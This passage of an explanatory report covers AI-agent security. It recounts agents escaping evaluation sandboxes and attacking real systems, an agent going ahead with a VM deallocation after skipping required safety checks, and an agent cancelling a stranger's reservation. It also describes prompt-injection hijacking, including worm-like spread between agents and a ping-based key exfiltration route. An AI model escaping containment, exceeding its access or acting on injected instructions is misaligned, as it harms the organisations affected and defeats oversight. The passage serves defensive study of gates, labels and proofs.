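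The outside investigation supports the account of what the agents did, but not the account of how staff responded. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their findings. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded OpenAI's earlier training incidents and its internal investigation, so the list of missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

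OpenAI later tested some of the safeguards it had left out. In preliminary experiments, its normal product set-up made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. These model-level safeguards could also fail, but without them OpenAI had been relying on the sandbox to contain the agents. OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

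### Bad construction or better agents?

One explanation of the July escape is that OpenAI built a poor sandbox. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that even an openly available model from 2025, with suitable hacking tools, could have escaped this way and broken into most networks. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), by the Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Green, also criticises how the sandbox was built and how OpenAI responded. Green points out that OpenAI rebuilt the package store without fixing a flaw in the underlying operating system that had been public for weeks. Agents used a flaw of that kind on 19 July to extend their access.

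Other cases fit this explanation. Willison reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, there was access. Claude needed no sophisticated escape to reach the real systems, which it treated as part of the exercise. CoSAI describes another test in which models got past a hardened sandbox because its builders had made a mistake, although a warning about it had been in the Linux documentation for a decade.

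Careful engineering can fix poor construction, but it may not solve the problem for good. A boundary that holds against today's agents may fail against next year's, even if nobody changes the boundary.

Agents at OpenAI found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within the first day of testing. A company can patch only the flaws it knows about, and the number that remain is unknown.

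*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The tester blamed the large number of features that an attacker could target, including harmless-looking ones such as a display. According to a further passage, quoted in a reader's comment on the post, the agent could not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed with as few features as possible. However, the agent froze the computer, and the tester thought it might have escaped with more time.

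So how the machine is built matters a great deal, though the better-built one may only have delayed a breach. The test also complicates Anthropic's advice to trust standard components, since ordinary virtual machines are among the most standard software there is.

The clearest evidence that agents are improving comes from a test of breaking into a network, not escaping a sandbox. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network that the institute built with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every completed run, without human help. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a much smaller, weakly defended network.

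*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

The conditions favoured the models because the testers had disabled the models' hacking safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the agents a head start. A real company with alert defenders might do better. But the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors came mainly from changes in the models, not from these advantages. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber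 test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

In the test of the hardened sandbox, however, newer models tried more of the standard attacks but missed the old mistake that earlier models had found. CoSAI suggests that safety training may have suppressed the behaviour. If so, the boundary held partly because the agents weren't using all their capabilities, and the result gives little assurance that the boundary would be enough on its own.

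Bad construction probably explains most of what happened in July. A package store with no internet access and no shared credential would have closed the main routes, and staff had at least three chances to stop the tests. But the capability results mean that the same carelessness becomes more dangerous with each generation of models, and that ordinary good practice may stop being enough. A firm can't test its sandbox once and rely on it from then on, as it can with a payment ceiling.

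A good sandbox may let people stop approving individual commands, but someone still has to patch it, remove unneeded connections and respond to alarms. OpenAI recommends continuously using AI agents to attack a company's own defences, because a harmless-looking change can open a gap at any time. CoSAI wants software to check before every run that the sandbox blocks what it should, and to raise an alert when an agent tries something forbidden. In June, the alert worked, but people decided to let the test continue.

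Green raises a problem that better sandboxes would not solve. The agents at OpenAI ran in separate sandboxes, but instructions that one left in the shared store changed what others did. He compares this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The two halves of the worm are a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one. Personal agents that read email, chat and shared documents could pass such messages on without leaving their sandboxes. Anthropic's staff had encountered a small version of this risk when they posted their phishing prompt in Slack.

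Agents have also kept escaping isolation. Green notes that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside the company. His worm argument would still apply if agents stopped escaping, because many are built to read and write messages.

### Harm through permitted channels

CoSAI gives a small example of an agent causing harm without escaping its sandbox. A personal agent trying to book a gym class for its user found that the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled a stranger's. The agent had legitimate access to the system. The gym had checked whether the agent could use the cancellation function, but not whose reservation it was cancelling. CoSAI calls this a failure of authority rather than containment.

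The invoice agent could do similar harm even in an excellent sandbox. Suppose its programs run in a minimal virtual machine with one read-only folder, its network connections reach only the mail server, the order system and the payment service, and a proxy holds the bank key. A hijacked agent can't steal the key, read the payroll or pay an account that isn't on the list. But it can still attach the firm's confidential prices to a reply, or send one supplier's money to another supplier on the list.

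It can also pay the same invoice twice without an attacker, perhaps because the supplier sent a reminder. The second payment of 1,840 euros, like the first, goes to an approved account, is well below the ceiling and uses a valid key.

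## Policies on tool calls and data flows

If the payment service kept a record of paid invoice numbers, it could refuse the second payment of 1,840 euros. It would then be acting as a policy gate, a program outside the agent that checks each tool call against written rules and allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. The supplier list and the ceiling are also rules of this kind, and a gate can hold many more. The firm might write these:

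- Looking up an order, or replying to a listed supplier: allow.
- Paying a listed supplier up to 1,000 euros, for an invoice number with no earlier payment: allow.
- The same payment between 1,000 and 5,000 euros: ask the bookkeeper.
- Any other call: refuse.

The last rule covers all the calls that nobody thought of. Without it, the gate would only stop the problems its author had foreseen.

### A gate in production

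Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. Two of its engineers describe its rules in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). The agent can read without asking, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes similar rules for agents on its software development platform. By default, these agents can read without approval but need it to write or delete. Administrators can also deny a tool completely, which hides it from the agent.

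The Microsoft engineers call their boundary safe but complain that it treats every change alike. Restarting a spare test machine takes the same command as restarting a server that customers depend on. They write that "the human is still operating the system one click at a time" if every meaningful action needs approval.

One reported incident shows how a gate can fail without an attacker. An agent had instructions to run five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its hardware). The logging service stopped working after the third check, and the agent went ahead, relying on a similar past case in which deallocation had been safe. The five checks were only an instruction to the model, and the approval policy didn't cover the path the agent used.

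Microsoft is building a guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and how current and well supported the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would proceed, and the rest would wait for a person. The engineers say this is the least settled part of their design. If the guard uses a model to judge the evidence, that part will be a model-level safeguard.

The way a gate applies its rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes a product that applies "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, then "ask" rules. Because "allow" comes before "ask", any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation and skip an approval that the administrator required. In Autonomous mode, the product automatically approves calls that match an "ask" rule. If no rule matches and the tool has no approval requirement of its own, the call runs. An administrator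 can also write a hook, a custom check that runs before the call. A hook can override even a "deny" rule, although the system logs the override.

Each of these choices has practical reasons behind it. But in Autonomous mode nobody looks at the deployments, even though an administrator who writes "ask before deployments" probably expects someone to look at each one.

The rules also match the text of a command rather than its effect. A rule against delete commands in the command-line tools doesn't cover a Python script that deletes the same thing, so Python needs its own rule. Microsoft's engineers recently closed a similar gap that let the agent perform a blocked action through another channel. In another case, an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after a customer connected it, and nothing in the protocol would have detected the change.

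### Labels for trust and secrecy

Even a gate with no such gaps can miss a fraud if it doesn't track where the values in a call came from. Suppose the bookkeeper stops updating bank details and lets the agent pay whatever account a known supplier's invoice gives. An email then arrives in the supplier's name, with an invoice for 840 euros and a note that the company has changed banks. The payment looks the same whether the note is genuine or forged. The supplier is on the list, the amount is low, and the invoice number is new. The only warning sign is that the account number came from an email, which anybody could have sent.

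Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before each tool call. The idea dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES.

One label records integrity, meaning whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The other records confidentiality, for example as the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives a new piece of data *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is the "join" of the old ones, written ⊔:

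ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join always takes the stricter option. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result. If the bookkeeper, the buyer and the director may read a price list, and the bookkeeper, the director and a supplier may read a letter, then only the bookkeeper and the director may read a summary of both.

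This tracking is fairly precise in ordinary programs but not in language models, because anything a model has read could have influenced what it writes, and there is no reliable way to tell what did. The cautious approach is to label the model's output with the join of the labels on everything in its context (the text it is currently working from), so after the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes is labeled untrusted.

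Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules that they say are enough for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action.** A call with real consequences can proceed only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter, such as the account in a payment, are trusted too.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data out can proceed only if every recipient may read that data.

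A call that only sends data needs to meet just one of the two conditions. If nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send, the call is allowed on the assumption that the agent is doing what the user wanted. Otherwise an attacker may be behind the message, so it can only go to people who were already entitled to read its contents.

These rules deal with two of the invoice agent's problems. A hijacked agent can't attach the firm's confidential prices to a reply, because the supplier isn't permitted to read them. It also can't pay the new account, because the account number is untrusted.

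The trusted-action rule also blocks legitimate payments. The agent always reads an email before it decides to pay, which makes its context untrusted, so the bookkeeper would have to approve every invoice. Costa and colleagues measured the effect of such rules on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. A basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without checks, but only 37.5% when the system blocked every call that broke the rules.

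### A planner and a quarantined model

The usual remedy, which Willison proposed in 2023, is to split the work between two models. One model decides what to do and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary program runs the plan. When the plan needs something from an email, the program passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a labelled value. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt that value, but it can't add a step to the plan. Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy for that tool. One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids a money transfer if either the recipient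 or the amount is untrusted.

FIDES is more flexible. It hides untrusted results in variables, so the planning model receives a name such as "email 1" instead of the text. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or to the quarantined model. It can also read the variable's contents, but that makes its context untrusted from then on. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer even when it is based on untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain a hidden instruction.

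With this design, the fake change of bank goes as follows:

1. The planner has seen only the bookkeeper's instruction to pay today's invoices. It calls the inbox tool, and the email goes into a variable.
2. The quarantined model extracts the supplier, the order number, the amount and the account. All four values stay untrusted.
3. The planner writes a payment call that uses the extracted account.
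4. The gate finds an untrusted label on the account and refuses the call or escalates it to the bookkeeper, who can phone the supplier on a number she already has.

This works even if the email fools both models. But the gate would also block a genuine change of bank, because the label only records where the number came from.

To pay ordinary invoices without asking a person, the firm has to keep untrusted values out of the payment. It can go back to taking the account from the supplier list. Taking the amount from the order system instead of the invoice is harder, because the agent finds the order using a number from the email. The sender can choose which order the agent looks up, so FIDES would label the result untrusted.

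The firm could instead start from its open orders. For each order, the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether today's mail contains a matching invoice, yes or no. If the answer is yes, the agent pays the amount in the order to the account on the list. If the firm's policy allows payments based on a yes-or-no answer, nobody has to approve the payment. Someone who sends a fake invoice could still get a real supplier paid too early, but couldn't choose the account or the amount.

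Many tasks can't be rearranged like this. Under its policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but with GPT-4o it completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 37.5% for the basic agent under the same policies. Costa and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures were intended, because many of the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want it to do.

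*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that fixes the whole plan before any tool runs. Turning on the label checks reduced successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark to zero, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because ordinary work often requires acting on outside information.

Checking a whole plan in advance is useful when a step needs a person's approval. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If tool calls are checked only when the agent makes them, it may analyse an alert for hours and then fail because its plan never included the approval. Their system finds the missing step at the start and lets the planner add it.

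### Counting approvals

An agent may still be able to finish a task after a policy blocks a tool call if it can ask a person to approve the call. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made information-flow control look worse than it is because they compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one whose actions nobody checked. Many companies require the unprotected agent to ask before every consequential action, so a fair comparison should count those approvals too.

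They propose two measures. Let *v* be the number of calls in a run that break the rules and therefore need a person. For a set of *n* tasks:

HITL load = the sum of *v* over all the tasks that the agent completes

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / *n*

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes two with no approvals and one with three approvals, and fails the fourth after asking for approval five times. Its HITL load is 3, because the failed task doesn't count. Its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%.

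Because HITL load leaves out failed tasks, an agent can get a low load by failing at tasks that would have needed approval, so the load needs to be read alongside the completion rate. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a HITL load of 7.8, against 59.4 for a basic agent, but it completed 56.3% of the tasks, against the basic agent's 72.2%.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, an agent designed to need fewer approvals. It uses the same enforcement as FIDES, but its planner has access to the rules and the label on its own context, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means vouching for it so that its label changes from untrusted to trusted.

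Their example is an email with ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without asking first, its context becomes untrusted and all ten actions need approval, so *v* = 10 and the agent can finish the task only if it may ask ten times. If it first asks the user to endorse the email, that one approval covers all ten items, so *v* = 1.

But a request to endorse the whole email covers more than a request to approve one action. Suppose the email lists ten actions and the seventh sends a file to a stranger. A user who approves each action separately can catch this when the agent reaches it, whereas a user who endorses the email must notice it in the text beforehand, or the agent will send the file. HITL load counts how often the agent interrupts people, not how much each answer permits.

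The table below shows the results with GPT-5, the newest model they tested on AgentDojo. In the first row, the agent asks before every consequential action, and in the second, the same agent asks only when a call breaks the rules.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | HITL load | Tasks completed with no approvals (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
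| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA needed about one human approval for every eleven tasks it completed, and it completed more tasks than the basic agent. Labels alone helped much less. Most of the improvement came from a planner that was given the rules and could work within them, which requires a capable model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more human approvals than FIDES (HITL load) and completed fewer tasks without any (TCR@0).

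PRUDENTIA also cost more to run. In the GPT-4o tests, where the researchers could estimate the price, it cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels. That was still less than seven cents per task, which is probably less than the cost of a bookkeeper's time when the agent interrupts them.

Some tasks need no approvals. On a second benchmark, WASP, agents had to comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites. PRUDENTIA required no approvals and no attack succeeded, because the agent could choose its next step without reading untrusted text. Attacks hijacked the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

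### Browsers and blocked calls

Policies are harder to apply to a web browser. A payment tool only makes payments, but a click in a browser can follow a link, publish a comment or delete an account. A single page from an honest shop may also mix the shop's own text with customers' reviews and a saved card number.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts information-flow control to agents that use websites. The user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the parts of each page. The system hides untrusted and confidential parts from the planner. Because the user may be logged in to trusted sites, the system treats clicks there as consequential and asks for approval when untrusted data could have influenced a click.

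Researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Most of the attacks were hidden instructions. Whenever the planning model read one, the testers replaced its next action with the one the attacker wanted, so that even a well-trained model gave no protection. No attack succeeded with any of the five models. SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

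A user of SPIDES answers almost two questions per task. SOPGuard, a rival defence, averaged only 0.22 questions per completed task because it checks only data moving from one site to another, but between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks got past it. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with PRUDENTIA, but the figures suggest that the reduction in approvals depends heavily on how much the agent has to read and how clearly its tools are defined.

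In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) consider what should happen after the gate blocks a call. In many systems the agent just gets a refusal, and once its context is untrusted, reading more can never make it trusted again. APPA instead gives the agent the permitted steps that would resolve the problem, such as completing a missing prerequisite or passing the data through an approved program that removes secrets.

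The agent can also have a disposable copy of itself do its reading. Suppose a support agent has to read a web page where anyone can post. The copy reads the page and returns only a ticket number, a severity and a component, in a format the main agent set in advance. The system then discards the copy and everything it read. An attacker can still make the copy return the wrong severity, so the firm has to decide whether to trust the copy's answer.

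If the agent needs an exception, it can request approval for one exact call. The approval expires with that call, so an agent that gets permission to pay 840 euros to a new account can't use it for a second payment. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. A model could approve exceptions without any human involvement, but the judgment of whether an exception was justified would then depend on a model-level safeguard.

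APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks across two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs. Without APPA's suggested remedies, one model's completion rate on the office benchmark fell from 88% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded. A policy can easily block attacks by blocking most of the work, so the 88% completion rate is more impressive than the lack of successful attacks. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the office benchmark themselves, and it tests features that the rival policies in their comparison didn't have.

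APPA also keeps a log of completed actions, so a rule can allow an action only once. This would stop the invoice agent from paying the same invoice twice, unless the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost. The log would then have no record of the payment, and the rule would allow a second one. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend having the payment tool itself recognise repeated requests.

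### How restrictions spread

As agents combine more data, more of it ends up under strict labels, a problem known as label creep. It gets worse when agents work in groups, because each agent passes labels on with its messages. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using no language models, only thousands of made-up tasks spread over different arrangements of agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it, since the rules might block those calls.

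The arrangement of the agents mattered a great deal. When agents could talk to each other directly, fewer of them handled sensitive data just to pass it on. Splitting the work among more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow much faster than the number of agents. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 connections, while 20 have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too. The invoice firm could use one agent for confidential contracts and another for routine correspondence.

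Even the best arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels safely. Their simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since its agents never forget anything and it counts calls the rules might block, not calls they did block. But PRUDENTIA's endorsements and APPA's approvals also exist because something has to decide when a label is stricter than necessary, and in most of these systems a person makes that decision.

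### What the guarantees assume

The results above depend on correct labels. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clean comparison, but a firm can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. It has to decide, for example, whether to trust a shared folder that a contractor can edit, or a supplier list that someone updated last year from a letter.

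SPIDES depends on labels from people outside the firm. If the operator of a trusted site doesn't label part of a page, SPIDES treats that part as trusted and public. So if a trusted shop forgets to label its customer reviews, every visiting agent that uses SPIDES will treat them as trusted. Zverev and colleagues compare the labelling work to providing accessibility information, which many sites already do. The effort may be similar, but a missing SPIDES label can open a security hole.

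Costa and colleagues mention that a system could automatically upgrade a document to trusted after a detector finds no hidden instructions in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker would then only have to fool the detector for the rest of the system to treat the document as safe.

Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every consequential tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives an example of how easily a policy can be incomplete. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. Ping looks up the other computer's name, which sends a small message containing that name across the internet. A hidden instruction could make the agent read a secret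 key and put it in the name, which would deliver the key to the attacker.

A tool can also do more than one thing in a single call, like the one in APPA's tests that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A gate that checks only the agent's current labels would allow the call, because the labels don't reflect the secret data until after the email has been sent. APPA avoids this problem by taking into account what the tool will read before deciding, but that requires an accurate description of the tool.

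All of these systems trust the user. If an attacker persuades the bookkeeper to type in the new account number herself, the system labels the number as trusted and lets the payment through, much as happened with the password file in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

Finally, the tests assume that the person who answers the escalated questions never makes a mistake. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only on harmless tasks, and assumed that a person would refuse any request that came from an attack. Zverev and colleagues ran attacks, but their simulated approver always refused the attacker's chosen actions. For attacks that used false data instead of instructions, the approver refused any call that another AI model judged the attacker to have influenced. The finding of no successful attacks therefore applies to SPIDES with an ideal approver. Real approvers make errors, so the success rate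 would be higher for attacks that lead to a question.

### Which approvals the labels replace

People approve agents' actions to catch both attacks and mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace approval only for catching attacks. If the account comes from the supplier list, the amount comes from a trusted order, and no untrusted text influenced the decision to pay, the bookkeeper doesn't need to check the payment for hidden instructions. The labels are probably better at that check than she is, because they work the same way on the hundredth invoice as on the first.

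These policies do little to prevent mistakes. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The description was untrusted, so by ignoring it the agent kept its context trusted, and the rules allowed the change. A more careful agent would have read the description and then had to ask for approval. Labels probably wouldn't have saved Microsoft's virtual machine either, since the agent relied on its own memory and not on anything an attacker had written.

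PRUDENTIA's count of 7.3 approvals doesn't include any human review of calls that pass the label check. A firm that also wants someone to check those calls for wrong amounts, broken deliveries and bad judgement would have to add approvals back.

For the labels to be meaningful, people would also still have to decide which sources to trust, write a policy for each tool, and update both when the firm changes its software or suppliers. They would also have to answer the remaining questions, which are harder on average than the ones the labels removed because they all involve a possible path from untrusted data to a real consequence.

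The labels can help with those questions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing approvers where each piece of data came from, since an attacker can't alter the labels. When asked to approve a payment of 840 euros to a supplier, the bookkeeper would see that the account number came from an email that arrived this morning and differs from the one on record.

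## Proofs of safety against a world model

A payment can pass every check on labels and amounts and still do damage later. Suppose the invoice agent pays a genuine invoice for 4,900 euros on Tuesday, to an account on the supplier list, leaving the firm unable to pay its staff on Friday. To prevent this, a check has to predict the payment's consequences.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such predictions mathematically and requiring a proof. Its "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof certificate showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

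They argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a failure. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also draw a comparison with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

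### One payment through the three parts

On Tuesday the firm has 60,000 euros in the bank, and it owes 38,000 in wages on Friday. The three parts might look like this:

- **Specification.** The chance that the account holds less than 38,000 euros on Friday morning must be at most one in a million.
- **World model.** Rent of 6,000 euros goes out on Wednesday. Other direct debits will take somewhere between nothing and 9,000. A customer owes 10,000 and has a 97% chance of paying by Friday.
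- **Verifier.** A program looks for a proof that the specification still holds after the proposed payment.

The agent proposes to pay 4,900 euros. In the worst case, the account then holds 60,000 − 4,900 − 6,000 − 9,000 = 40,100 euros on Friday, which covers the wages even if the customer pays nothing. Within the model, the chance of a violation is zero, so the verifier issues a certificate and the payment goes out.

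The agent then proposes another payment of 4,900 euros. The worst case is now 35,200 euros, so covering the wages may depend on the customer paying. The verifier can prove only that the chance of a shortfall is at most 3%, far above the limit of one in a million, so the payment has to wait.

The model gives a probability for the customer but only a range for the direct debits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such ranges for things nobody can predict well, including people. The model lists everything a person might do, and the proof has to hold for each.

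Realistic proofs are much longer than this one. Finding them can take enormous effort, but a program of only a few hundred lines can check them. The agent could therefore write the proof itself, even if nobody trusts the agent or understands how it works. If the payment service refuses every payment that lacks a valid proof, the proof requirement is a hard constraint.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker versions of each part, which they rank by how much safety each would provide. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification at all, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. A panel of people who judge the system by their intuitions and preferences is at level 1. A hand-written rule about one limited property, such as the wage rule, is at level 3.

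### What a certificate guarantees

Writing ε for the highest acceptable chance of a violation, a certificate establishes that

P(violation, according to the world model) ≤ ε

If the model leaves something open, as with the direct debits, this must hold for every possibility the model allows.

A small ε can still allow frequent violations. If each of *n* independent actions carries a certificate for the same ε, then

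P(at least one violation) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

A payment company that runs agents for thousands of firms might make a million payments a day. If ε is one in a million, the chance of at least one violation in a day can reach 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The true chance may be much lower, because ε is only an upper limit. But to guarantee a daily chance below 1%, the company would need an ε of about one in 100 million. It could also ask for a proof that covers the whole day at once, which would usually be harder to find.

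All of this assumes that the model is right. Say the tax office takes 15,000 euros on Thursday, more than the model allows for, and the customer is late. The account falls to 34,100 euros and the firm can't pay the wages, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most δ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model has at least a (1 − δ)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality over *n* steps. With δ at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and practically zero over a million. The proof doesn't establish δ, so somebody has to estimate it. Errors in a model also tend to affect many actions at once. If the company's model leaves out a tax deadline, thousands of certificates could fail on the same afternoon.

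### The only path to control?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Even AI systems that nobody understands would have to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that "provable" means the laws of physics rule out the harm. No AI system, however clever, can break those laws.

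Part of this claim is true almost by definition, because if a guarantee means a proof, only proofs can provide one. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one where people have very good reason to expect safety. Their argument is about the second, and it leaves open whether other methods could make AI safe enough without a guarantee.

Omohundro has also argued that the approach is "not optional", citing Gödel's completeness theorem. He reasons that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof, and that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. But the theorem covers only statements that follow from a given set of axioms. Someone must first write axioms that describe the system and its surroundings well enough to imply that it is safe, and those axioms are the world model. Even then, the proof may be too long for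 anyone to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, are more cautious. They argue that advanced AI needs guarantees of this kind, but they want research on proofs to continue alongside testing and other methods, and they accept that there may be other ways to get a guarantee.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what a short circuit might do to the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

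The fullest reply is Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is correct, a proof can rely on it without a complete description of the starting conditions.

The range for the direct debits works the same way. Wider ranges make the proof safer but limit what the agent can do. If the firm had widened this range to 15,000 euros, the model would have covered the tax payment, but the verifier would have blocked even the 4,900 euros on Tuesday.

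Ammann also wants a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions while the system runs. When they differ, a simpler and more cautious backup takes over. This means the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover the situation a step or two from now, not that the main system will be safe forever. The design suits a self-driving car, which can slow down and pull over, better than it suits payments. The firm may have no way to get its money back, and the monitor might detect the missing tax payment only when the money leaves the account.

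#### Modelling bodies and minds

The sharpest dispute is about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested requiring proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

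Ammann replies that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell and show that none can get the virus inside. The test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that the wider defence system built on it is beyond current abilities.

This question is far easier than the one Dickson attacks, but also narrower. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, and a proof about how viruses enter cells would not rule that out.

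The two sides are closer on human behaviour. Dickson argues that nobody can model whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people, because the answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It fits better where the science is solid, as in running electricity grids or supply chains.

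That concession matters a lot for AI agents, because many of them mainly read and write ordinary language. The firm could perhaps get useful proofs about the invoice agent's payments, but not about whether its emails will offend a supplier.

#### Defining harm

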